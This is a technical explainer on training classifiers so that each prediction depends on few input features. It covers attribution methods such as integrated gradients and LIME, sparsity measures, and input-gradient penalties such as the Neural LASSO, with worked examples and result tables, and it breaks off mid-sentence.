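# Sparsity constraints on input attributions: training classifiers to rely on few features for each input

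## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on few features for one input?

A sparsity constraint on input attributions requires a classifier, during training, to base each prediction on only a few input features. A feature is one dimension of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. Different predictions may depend on different features, whereas the older practice is to discard most features for every input. The constraint is usually meant to make predictions easier to explain, since a person can check a few reasons for a decision but would struggle to check hundreds. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2024 and use small image, text and tabular models.

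*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an applicant with a job, a bank account and no criminal record. A bank refuses her a large loan because she has no credit history. The bank's model may use dozens of features, and several count in her favour, but having a credit history would be enough to change the refusal to an approval. For the next applicant, a different feature, such as the size of the loan, may decide the outcome.

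The number of features the refusal depends on varies with how we measure dependence. Suppose the model is a weighted sum of forty features, all with nonzero weights. A small change to any of them changes the applicant's score slightly, so if we count the features that affect the score, the answer is forty. But if we count how many features have to change to reverse the decision, the answer is one. We need some notation to distinguish these two measures.

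### Gradients, baselines and attributions

A classifier with $d$ features and $K$ classes is a function that takes an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ and returns $K$ probabilities. A neural network usually computes an unbounded score for each class first, the logit $z_k(x)$, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}},\qquad \log p_k(x)=z_k(x)-\log\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}.$$

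The expression on the right is the log probability. With only two classes a single logit $z$ is enough, and $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

The input gradient is the list of derivatives of one of these outputs, call it $F$, with respect to each feature at one particular input:

$$\nabla_x F(x)=\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

Each entry of the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the gradient itself as an explanation, because the gradient of the probabilities is perpendicular to the decision boundary and its large entries mark the features whose change would alter the prediction. One weakness they note is that the gradient can be small for every feature when the input is far from the boundary.

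That weakness depends partly on which output one differentiates. With two classes, the chain rule gives $\nabla p=p(1-p)\nabla z$ and $\nabla\log p=(1-p)\nabla z$, where $p$ is the probability and $z$ is the logit. At a logit of 5, $p$ is 0.993 and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0066, so the gradient of the probability is about 150 times smaller than the gradient of the logit. The gradients have the same direction in this case, but with three or more classes their directions can differ too. The difference in size will matter for counting features, because some measures of sparsity depend on the overall size of a vector and others don't.

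An attribution is a more general object: a vector with one number per feature, giving that feature's contribution to the prediction. The input gradient is the simplest attribution. Many others need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever made this input distinctive. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image for vision models and an all-zero word embedding for text, and advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by how far the feature travelled:

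$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The input gradient of the bank's weighted sum is its list of forty weights $w_i$, which is the same for every applicant, so the gradient is never sparse. The integrated gradient of column $i$ is $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$. If the baseline is a typical applicant, and this applicant matches it in everything except her missing credit history, then thirty-nine of the forty attributions are exactly zero. The two results differ for the same model because the gradient measures how the output would change if a column moved, while the integrated gradient measures how much each column contributes to the difference in output between this applicant and the baseline.

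A toy function from Sundararajan and colleagues shows the opposite mismatch. Let $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although moving from a baseline of 0 changed the output by 1. This is called saturation, where the gradient is near zero at an input but a larger change would still alter the output. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the input. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output.

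Integrated gradients always satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the change in output, $F(x)-F(x')$. It also gives zero to any feature the function does not depend on, and identical attributions for two networks that compute the same function with different weights. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, the one that uses a straight line is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three further characterisations that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published in 2025. It also notes that all these results fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so none of them shows that integrated gradients is right without assumptions.

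Another example in Sundararajan and colleagues shows how much those assumptions matter for sparsity. Let the function be $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all orders, assigns half to each. The two methods thus give a one-feature and a two-feature explanation of the same function at the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them somewhat subjective, which seems fair. Any claim that a model has sparse attributions therefore depends on the attribution method and, often, on the baseline.

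*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines an attribution as sparse when irrelevant and weakly relevant features get negligible values, so that a short explanation can leave them out without misleading a customer or a regulator. Since these values don't have to be zero, someone has to choose a cutoff for what counts as negligible.

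### One short list for every input, or a short list for each

The classical way to make a model depend on few features is to choose them once. Lasso regression does this for linear models. Given inputs $x_i$ with targets $y_i$, it minimises

$$\sum_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j| ,$$

and as $\lambda$ grows, more of the coefficients $\beta_j$ become exactly zero. A column with a zero coefficient drops out for everyone. This is global sparsity.

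Sparse weights don't guarantee that a neural network relies on few features, because each feature has many weights. Suppose the first layer has 50 hidden units, and a penalty sets 90% of its weights to zero at random positions. A given feature loses all 50 of its connections with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about half a percent, so nearly every feature can still affect the output. Real penalties don't place zeros at random, but Chalasani and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. An L1 penalty on the weights (a penalty on the sum of their absolute values, as in the lasso) produced much sparser integrated gradients in logistic regression, but in convolutional image networks it helped far less than adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) at equal accuracy.

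Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, solve the problem by tying all the weights of a feature to one number. Their model adds a linear part to an ordinary network, $f(x)=\theta^{T}x+g_W(x)$, and training solves

$$\min_{\theta,W}\; L(\theta,W)+\lambda\|\theta\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|W^{(1)}_j\|_\infty\le M|\theta_j|\ \text{ for every feature } j .$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss, and $W^{(1)}_j$ holds the weights that connect feature $j$ to the first hidden layer. The constraint caps the size of each of those weights at $M$ times the size of the feature's linear coefficient, $\theta_j$. When $\theta_j$ reaches zero, the cap is also zero, so the feature is removed from the whole network. The method reduces to the lasso when $M=0$, because the network part then has no input, and it becomes an ordinary network without feature selection when $M$ is very large.

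The training procedure starts from a fully trained dense network and raises $\lambda$ in small steps. At each setting, it alternates a normal gradient step with a correction that shrinks $\theta$ and restores the constraint. It continues until no feature is left, which produces a series of models ranging from all features to none. Lemhadri and colleagues report that training from sparse to dense instead got stuck in solutions that generalised worse. On a dataset of protein levels in mice, about 35 proteins were enough for the best accuracy. As a check, they added 13 columns of pure noise to the 13 columns of the Boston housing data. Test error was lowest with 13 features, 12 of which were real.

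This kind of sparsity suits the protein study, because a laboratory that needs only 35 proteins can stop paying to measure the rest. Lemhadri and colleagues also trained a model to tell handwritten fives from sixes with 220 pixels, and it uses the same 220 pixels for every image, wherever the pen strokes are. This kind of sparsity is wrong for the loan example, because a lender that kept only its five best columns would do well on average but lose the rarer column that decides an unusual case, such as a recent bankruptcy.

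Per-input sparsity asks for less: each prediction should depend on few features, and the few may change. The difference shows up neatly in a general form that Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, give for networks with built-in attributions,

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,x_i+\phi_0 .$$

If the coefficients $\alpha_i$ are the same for all inputs, the model is typically linear, and setting some of them to zero is the lasso again. Letting the coefficients vary with $x$ means that different ones can be zero for different inputs. *The Contextual Lasso* implements this almost literally. It divides the features into explanatory and contextual ones. The explanatory features enter a sparse linear model, and a deep network uses the contextual features to compute that model's coefficients, including which are zero. In *Locally Sparse Neural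 Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger, 2021), the network likewise learns a separate subset of features for each sample.

A globally sparse model has a short explanation for every input, because an accurate explanation can only name features the model uses. But a model can have short explanations without being globally sparse. Sun and colleagues report that in common models with many terms, changing a few features is often enough to reverse a decision, and that some of these models need fewer changes than a globally sparse model does.

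### Cutting the explanation down after training

A much easier way to get a short list of features is to leave the classifier unchanged and shorten the explanation. The best-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) present in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They argue that no user can follow a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can see every weight.

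LIME explains one prediction at a time. It represents the input as a list of pieces that can be present or absent, such as words in a document or patches of similar pixels in an image. It makes thousands of variants by deleting random pieces, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to variants closer to the original. It then fits a linear model $g(z')=w_g\cdot z'$ to the classifier's outputs, with at most $K$ nonzero weights. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so LIME uses the lasso to add features until it has $K$, then refits their weights by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues report that this took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 variants.

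Short lists of this kind can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and the top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have no bearing on either subject. But the length of the list, $K$, is a setting, so it carries no information about the classifier. A model that responds to 4,000 words and a model that responds to four can both get a ten-word explanation, and the explanation doesn't show how many words the model responds to.

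A short explanation can omit features that a classifier depends on. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross and colleagues joined the columns of two unrelated datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer, and trained a network on the combination. Its test accuracy averaged 92% but fell to 81% when they removed the four iris columns, so the network clearly depended on them. Yet LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the cancer data. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a pathological case, because LIME works best when features can be meaningfully deleted, and continuous measurements can't be. On text, LIME and the input gradient agreed closely on the words they both identified, but LIME identified fewer words.

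The features LIME lists also depend partly on chance. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same prediction of the same random forest, each time drawing 1,000 new variants and listing five features. Only three features appeared consistently. The other two varied between runs, partly because the variants are random and partly because the lasso tends to select spurious features early. Zhou and colleagues propose drawing more variants until the choice of features is statistically reliable, which makes the list reproducible but doesn't reduce the influence of the features left off it.

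Training that pushes the attributions of most features towards zero changes the function that the network computes. A ten-feature explanation is then short because the other attributions are small. This is a stronger result than truncation offers, but the constrained function may predict less well, a risk that truncation avoids. Small attributions also do not necessarily mean that the network ignores those features, as saturation suggests.

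### Counting features

Researchers use at least five measures of how many features a prediction depends on, though some are not really counts. Suppose a model has four features and the magnitudes of its input gradient at one input are $(10,\,2,\,0.9,\,0)$. Let $c_1,\dots,c_d$ be the magnitudes, $c_{(1)}\le\dots\le c_{(d)}$ the same numbers in increasing order, and $s_i=c_i/\sum_j c_j$ each feature's share of the total. The last column of the table uses the example vector multiplied by ten.

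| Measure | Formula | (10, 2, 0.9, 0) | (100, 20, 9, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonzero count (L0) | number of $c_i\neq 0$ | 3 | 3 |
| Count above a fixed threshold of 1 | number of $c_i>1$ | 2 | 3 |
| Effective number of features | number of $c_i\ge\frac{1}{10}\max_j c_j$ | 2 | 2 |
| L1 norm | $\sum_i c_i$ | 12.9 | 129 |
| Gini index | $1-2\sum_k \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{d-k+1/2}{d}$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
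| Entropy | $-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. To compute it here, we sort the magnitudes in increasing order (0, 0.9, 2 and 10), multiply them by 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and add the products to get 2.5625. The index is one minus twice this sum divided by the total magnitude, or $1 - 2(2.5625)/12.9 \approx 0.603$. Four equal magnitudes would give 0. With $d$ features, the maximum is $1-1/d$, reached when only one magnitude is nonzero. This maximum is 0.75 for four features and close to 1 for an image.

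Entropy, by contrast, is low for concentrated vectors. Exponentiating it gives something like a count of entries. Here $e^{0.67}$ is about 1.96, so the vector is about as spread out as one with two equal entries. Some papers square the magnitudes before taking shares, which gives about 1.2 equal entries for the same vector, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.

Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez introduced the effective number of features in *The Neural LASSO* (2017), along with a penalty on input gradients. They compute this measure for each example and average over examples. They trained an ordinary network on the atheism and Christianity posts, with 5,000 possible words as features, and its average was 4,167. So networks don't become sparse in this sense by themselves, at least on that dataset.

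Multiplying by a constant matters in practice because models differ in the overall steepness of their outputs. If $(10, 2, 0.9, 0)$ is the gradient of a logit at $z=5$, the gradient of the probability at the same point has an L1 norm of about 0.086 instead of 12.9. The effective number, the Gini index and the entropy do not change. Comparing L1 norms between two models therefore mixes differences in how steep the function is with differences in how unevenly the steepness is spread across the features. A fixed threshold has the same defect, which is why the threshold is set relative to the largest entry.

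The cutoff of one tenth is a convention. In the example, 0.9 falls just below the cutoff of 1. A cutoff of one twelfth would raise the effective number to 3, and a cutoff of 0.67 would lower it to 1. *Right for the Right Reasons*, an earlier paper by two of *The Neural LASSO*'s three authors, used 0.67, which typically kept 2 to 5% of the gradient entries. It also reported that the number of entries above the cutoff fell roughly exponentially as the cutoff rose. An effective number of 20 can be compared with another model's 35 at the same cutoff, but it does not mean that the prediction depends on 20 features.

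Relative measures are unaffected by a change of scale only if it applies equally to all features. If the first column of the example is income in thousands of dollars, re-entering it in dollars reduces its gradient from 10 to 0.01. The effective number is still 2, but the two features are now the second and the third. Gradient-based counts therefore make sense only for standardised columns, and Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez did standardise their census and hospital data. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ grows as the gradient shrinks.

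An average can also hide differences between inputs. If nine applicants have one effective feature each and a tenth has 41, the average is five, though no applicant has five. The average also can't distinguish per-input sparsity from global sparsity, because a model that uses the same two columns for everyone and a model that uses a different pair for each applicant both score 2. Telling them apart requires counting how many features pass the threshold for at least one input.

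Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tried to settle the choice between measures on principle. They set out six properties, mostly from the study of wealth:

- Taking from a large entry and giving to a small one should lower sparsity ("Robin Hood").
- Multiplying everything by a constant should change nothing.
- Adding the same amount to every entry should lower sparsity.
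- Duplicating the whole vector should change nothing.
- Making one entry enormous should raise sparsity.
- Appending zeros should raise it.

Of the fifteen measures compared, only the Gini index has all six properties. The Hoyer measure, a normalised ratio of the L1 norm to the Euclidean length, has all except invariance under duplication. The nonzero count has two, and the L1 norm has one.

The example shows how the L1 norm fails the Robin Hood criterion. Moving one unit from the largest entry to the third gives $(9,\,2,\,1.9,\,0)$, a less concentrated explanation. The Gini index drops to 0.53 and the effective number rises to 3, but the L1 norm stays at 12.9 and the nonzero count at 3.

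The two versions of Shannon entropy that Hurley and Rickard tested have none of the six properties. Their formulas differ from the one above, so this result doesn't apply to entropy as defined here. Scaling every entry by the same factor leaves this entropy unchanged, because the factor cancels from every share, and moving magnitude from a large entry to a small one always raises it. But it fails on duplication, because duplicating the entries adds $\ln 2$, and on appended zeros, because they leave it unchanged.

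The Gini index isn't automatically the best choice for attributions either. It rises when zeros are added, which Hurley and Rickard list as a desirable property, but which makes datasets with different numbers of features harder to compare. Adding four features with zero gradient to the example, as a blank margin around an image might, raises the Gini index from 0.60 to 0.80, although the prediction depends on the same three features as before. This problem doesn't arise within one dataset, where the number of features is fixed.

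### Why training cannot minimise the count itself

Adding the nonzero count to the training loss doesn't train a classifier to rely on few features. Gradient descent adjusts each weight of the network in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the slope of a count is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't indicate which way to change the weights. If the third entry of the example shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5, or even to 0.001, the count remains 3. It falls to 2 only when the entry is exactly zero. The effective number has the same flaw, except that it jumps when an entry crosses one tenth of the largest entry.

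Trying every subset of features is impractical. Forty columns have about a trillion subsets, and Lemhadri and colleagues point out that choosing the best subset is NP-hard even for linear regression, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. That problem involves only one choice for the entire dataset, whereas per-input sparsity would need a choice for every example.

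Training therefore uses a substitute that has a slope, usually the L1 norm. Its slope with respect to every nonzero magnitude is 1, so it pushes the entry of 0.9 toward zero as strongly as the entry of 10. The sum of squares has slopes of 20, 4 and 1.8 for the three nonzero entries, so it pushes hardest on the largest and only weakly on entries close to zero. This is why L1 penalties tend to produce zeros, while squared penalties tend to produce many small numbers. Because the attributions depend on the network's weights, the chain rule turns these slopes into gradients for the weights.

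A network can halve the L1 norm of its attribution by halving every entry, which doesn't make the attribution any sparser. For example, halving $(10,\,2,\,0.9,\,0)$ gives $(5,\,1,\,0.45,\,0)$, which has the same effective number of features, Gini index and entropy. A lower training penalty is therefore not evidence that the network relies on fewer features. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez trained with the L1 norm of the input gradient but reported the effective number, so their results can show whether the network came to rely on fewer features or its function only became flatter.

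## How does a penalty on input gradients shorten explanations?

A gradient penalty adds the size of the input gradient to the training loss. Training then reduces the network's sensitivity to any feature that doesn't improve predictions enough to offset the penalty. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez used such a penalty in 2017 to make each prediction depend on few features, and called the method the Neural LASSO. The penalty is 25 years older than their method and was not originally meant for explanations.

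### Earlier gradient penalties

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed a gradient penalty in 1992 to make neural networks more accurate on new data. They called it double backpropagation. The idea is that a slight change in the input should not change the training loss much. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, write it for classifiers as

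$$\min_\theta\; H(y,\hat y)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\hat y$ for its predicted probabilities and $y$ for the true label. The cross-entropy $H(y,\hat y)=-\sum_k y_k\log\hat y_k$ is the usual training loss of a classifier, and here it equals minus the log probability of the correct class. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) notes that Drucker and LeCun had to work out the necessary derivatives by hand, which software now does automatically. It also reports consistent accuracy gains from penalties of this kind on image classification.

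In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross and colleagues applied the penalty only to features that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$\sum_n H(y_n,\hat y_n)+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

The last term is an ordinary penalty on the weights. The middle term is zero for unmarked features, so the network can be as sensitive to them as is useful for reducing the first term. Ross and colleagues also considered forcing the gradients of relevant features to be large, but nobody knows in advance how large they should be, and they should be small far from the decision boundary.

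They tested this loss on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They added a small grey patch to a random corner of each image. The patch's shade encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When they penalised the gradient inside the patches, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on normal MNIST. They also penalised the iris columns in their combined iris and cancer data. The network's accuracy was then almost the same with and without those columns, whereas removing them had lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 11 points. Both experiments measured the network's behaviour, and in both a smaller gradient on the marked features went together with less dependence on them, at least when the test removed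 or scrambled those features.

One limitation is that someone has to know which features are irrelevant. In a toy problem with two equally good rules, Ross and colleagues needed to annotate about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to switch the network from one rule to the other. Fifty were enough if every training batch included annotated examples. They also tried a version without annotation. It trains one network, then trains a second with a penalty on its input gradients wherever the first network's were largest, and repeats. On the MNIST images with patches, the second network already recovered normal accuracy. But this procedure produces several networks, and an expert still has to choose between them. They suggested several extensions, including an L1 penalty to make the gradients sparse.

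### The loss of the Neural LASSO

*The Neural LASSO* carries out that suggestion. It penalises every feature of every training example, so it needs no annotation:

$$L=H(y,\hat y)+\lambda_\theta\|\theta\|_1+\lambda_\nabla\Big\|\nabla_x H\big(\tfrac1K,\hat y\big)\Big\|_1 .$$

The second term is L1 weight decay, which Ross and colleagues include only for comparison, and no model in their experiments uses both penalties. The third term is the new one. Its inner part replaces the true label with a uniform guess over the $K$ classes:

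$$H\big(\tfrac1K,\hat y\big)=-\frac1K\sum_k\log\hat y_k .$$

This quantity is smallest when all classes are equally likely and grows as the probability of any class approaches zero, so it measures how certain the network is. Its gradient shows which features, if changed, would make the network more or less certain. Unlike the gradient in double backpropagation, this gradient doesn't depend on the true label, so one can also compute it for unlabelled inputs. Ross and colleagues found that penalising it worked better than penalising the gradients of the probabilities or of the log-odds, which for two classes is the logit.

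With two classes, the penalty has a simple form. Let $p$ be the probability of the first class and $z$ the logit. The gradients of the two log probabilities are $(1-p)\nabla z$ and $-p\nabla z$, so

$$\nabla_x H\big(\tfrac12,\hat y\big)=-\tfrac12\big[(1-p)-p\big]\nabla z=\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\nabla z,$$

and the L1 norm is

$$\big|p-\tfrac12\big|\;\|\nabla_x z\|_1 .$$

The first factor weights the examples by confidence. It is 0 at the decision boundary, 0.4 at a probability of 0.9, and never more than 0.5. The second factor is the steepness of the logit, summed over features. In double backpropagation, the gradient of the loss for an example of the first class is $-(1-p)\nabla z$, so the weighting factor is 0.5 at the boundary and only 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. The Neural LASSO therefore acts most strongly on confident predictions, while double backpropagation has little effect on them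 if they are correct.

With more classes, the gradient is $\sum_k(p_k-\frac1K)\nabla z_k$. It is zero when all classes are equally likely, but generally not on the boundary between two classes when there are ten.

### One training step

A network with one hidden unit shows how the penalty changes the weights. The hidden unit is $h=\max(0,\,w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$ and the logit is $z=2h$. The weights are $w=(1,\,0.2)$, the input is $x=(1,\,0.25)$, the first class is correct, and $\lambda_\nabla=0.1$.

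1. The forward pass computes the prediction. Here $h=1.05$ and $z=2.1$, so $p=0.891$ and the cross-entropy is 0.116.
2. A backward pass computes the input gradient. The logit gradient is $(2,\,0.4)$. Multiplying it by $p-\frac12=0.391$ gives $(0.782,\,0.156)$, whose L1 norm is 0.938.
3. A second differentiation computes how the total loss, which now contains that norm, changes with each weight.
4. The optimiser moves each weight a small distance against its derivative.

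The method differs from ordinary training in the third step. In this example, a larger weight affects the penalty both by making the logit steeper and by making the prediction more confident, which raises $|p-\frac12|$.

| Derivative of the loss | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | −0.218 | −0.055 |
| Penalty, through the steepness | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| Penalty, through the confidence | 0.467 | 0.117 |
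| Total with $\lambda_\nabla=0.1$ | −0.093 | 0.035 |

Without the penalty, both derivatives would be negative and both weights would grow. With it, $w_1$ still grows but $w_2$ shrinks, because the second feature contributes too little to this prediction to offset its share of the penalty. In real training, the derivatives are averaged over a batch of examples (128 for most networks in *The Neural LASSO*), so a feature that matters for some examples can keep its weights.

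Most of these networks use rectified linear units like the one above, which are off below zero and linear above it. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) shows why training with the penalty works even though the second derivative of such a unit is zero almost everywhere. While the same units stay on, the logit gradient doesn't change with the input, but it still changes with the weights, which is enough for training. The penalty jumps when a unit switches on or off, but averaging over a batch smooths the jumps.

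The extra differentiation slows training. Etmann counts the large linear operations per training step in a network with $L$ layers. Ordinary training needs $2L-1$, double backpropagation needs $4L-1$, and a penalty on the gradient of something other than the training loss, as in the Neural LASSO, needs $5L-2$. For a four-layer network, these come to 7, 15 and 18 operations. The only available measurement fits this count. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained a four-layer convolutional network with double backpropagation, and each batch took slightly more than twice as long as in ordinary training, close to the predicted ratio of 15/7, or about 2.1. They also found that networks with a gradient penalty may need more steps to converge.

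A faster approximation avoids the second differentiation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) computes the gradient once, treats its direction as fixed, moves the input a short distance that way, and divides the change in the loss by the distance. This takes two ordinary passes and was considerably faster for large networks. It estimates the Euclidean length of the gradient. To estimate the L1 norm instead, one would move every feature by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is also how a common form of adversarial training perturbs its inputs. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives an L1 gradient penalty from such training when the perturbations are very small. *DREG* (2026) lists the computation needed for the exact method, double backpropagation, as a drawback and proposes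 a penalty that works layer by layer.

### Why L1 leaves fewer features than L2

Features in real data often overlap, and the two norms treat overlapping features differently. Suppose two columns of a loan application carry almost the same information, but the second is slightly noisier. The network could separate good loans from bad ones with a gradient of 2 on the first column alone, a gradient of 2.2 on the second alone, or a mixture of the two.

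| Gradient | Sum of magnitudes (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| (1.10, 0.99) | 2.09 | 2.19 |
| (0, 2.2) | 2.20 | 4.84 |

All three gradients predict equally well. The L1 penalty is lowest when the network uses only the better column. The squared penalty is lowest when it uses both about equally, because halving a large entry lowers the penalty more than adding a second entry of about the halved size raises it. An explanation therefore includes one column under the L1 penalty and two under the squared penalty. If the two columns were equally good, the L1 penalty would be the same for every split, so it would not determine which column the explanation includes.

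Even the L1 norm rarely produces exact zeros under gradient descent. *Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) points out that lasso-penalised parameters don't reach exactly zero because the penalty has no unique slope at zero. With a step of 0.01, a parameter at 0.003 moves to −0.007, then back to 0.003, and keeps alternating. The same should hold for gradient entries, which is a good reason to count features with a threshold, as the effective number of features does.

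### Choosing the strength of the penalty

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross and colleagues recommend raising the penalty's strength, $\lambda_1$, until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal. The usual method, trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, fails here because the held-out data contain the same misleading patches as the training data. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with far too strong a penalty the network did no better than guessing.

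*The Neural LASSO* sets the penalty strength $\lambda_\nabla$ by fixing the ratio of the penalty term to the cross-entropy at the start of training. This cancels out differences in how the penalty is coded. For example, with 5,000 words as features, summing over them instead of averaging makes the penalty 5,000 times larger. If an untrained network has a cross-entropy of 0.69 and a gradient norm of 0.05, then $\lambda_\nabla=27.6$ makes the penalty term twice the cross-entropy.

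Ross and colleagues describe the ratios in their experiments, which run from 3:4 to 1:100, as initial cross-entropy to initial gradient loss. Taken literally, this means the penalty began larger than the cross-entropy in every experiment, and a hundred times larger on the text data. They don't report the resulting values of $\lambda_\nabla$, so someone repeating the work should test both readings of the ratio.

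In the two-class formula, the factor $|p-\frac12|$ starts small because an untrained network usually predicts probabilities near one half. If a typical probability moves from 0.52 to 0.9 during training, this factor grows from 0.02 to 0.4, so the penalty becomes twenty times larger even if the logit is no steeper. The initial ratio between the terms is therefore a poor predictor of their balance later in training.

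Too strong a penalty can also make a network misleadingly flat. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, trained a small network on a two-dimensional problem. When the penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, training began to push the gradient to zero in some areas, usually near the edge of the data.

### Less confident predictions

In preliminary experiments, Ross and colleagues noticed that networks trained with the gradient penalty were less certain of their predictions. The derivation above gives a direct reason. A network can lower $|p-\frac12|\,\|\nabla z\|_1$ by moving $p$ towards one half as well as by making the logit flatter. The "confidence" row of the worked example is the part of the derivative that pushes $p$ towards one half.

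A flatter logit also limits confidence. If the L1 norm of the logit gradient is at most $G$ on the way from the decision boundary to an input, and no feature changes by more than $r$ on the way, then the logit at the input is at most $Gr$. With $G=2$ and $r=0.5$, the logit is at most 1 and the probability at most 0.73. Any gradient penalty should have this effect. Ross and Doshi-Velez did find that networks trained with double backpropagation gave higher probabilities to the classes they didn't predict.

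Lower confidence doesn't necessarily change any decision, but it matters to someone who reads the probabilities. In the hospital data below, the penalised network was much less confident when it predicted survival than when it predicted death. The paper leaves open whether this made its probabilities more or less accurate.

### Results on six datasets

*The Neural LASSO* tests the method on six datasets. The synthetic one has 49 features and six regions. A large value in one of six indicator columns shows which region an example belongs to, and the label in each region is the sign of the product of two particular features. The Adult task is to predict from 89 census features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The sepsis task is to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The Newsgroups task uses the atheism and Christianity posts again, this time without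 headers, footers and quotations. The two image datasets are MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

Ross and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units for the first four datasets, and convolutional networks with six and nine layers for the images. The table gives the effective number of features, followed by performance on held-out data, which is AUC for the first four datasets and accuracy for the images. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

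| Dataset (features) | Logistic regression with lasso | Ordinary network | L1 weight decay | Gradient penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic (49) | 5; 0.498 | 8; 0.943 | 5; 0.961 | 2; 0.994 |
| Adult (89) | 10; 0.905 | 35; 0.905 | 15; 0.910 | 9; 0.910 |
| Sepsis (47) | 23; 0.807 | 35; 0.708 | 27; 0.816 | 20; 0.827 |
| Newsgroups (5,000) | 38; 0.798 | 4,167; 0.900 | 269; 0.862 | 35; 0.820 |
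| MNIST (784) | – | 408; 99.3% | – | 166; 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072) | – | 1,472; 80.9% | – | 1,432; 79.3% |

The synthetic result is the clearest because the right answer is known. The penalised network uses two effective features on average, the same number that are multiplied together in each region, and predicts better than the other models. (The label also depends on the region indicators, which this count leaves out.) The network can't be using one fixed pair for all inputs, since that pair would carry no information about the label in regions that use other features. This is good evidence that the method can produce per-input sparsity, not just global sparsity.

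On the other datasets, the averages don't answer that question. On Adult, the logistic regression has 10 effective features, which are the same for everyone because the model is linear. The penalised network needs 9, which may vary between people, and its AUC is only 0.005 higher. For this task, a lender who wants short explanations would lose little by using the much simpler model.

### Gradient penalty against weight decay

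In a linear model the weights are the gradient, so an L1 penalty on one is an L1 penalty on the other. In a network with hidden layers, the gradient with respect to a feature combines many weights. For a network with one hidden layer, it is

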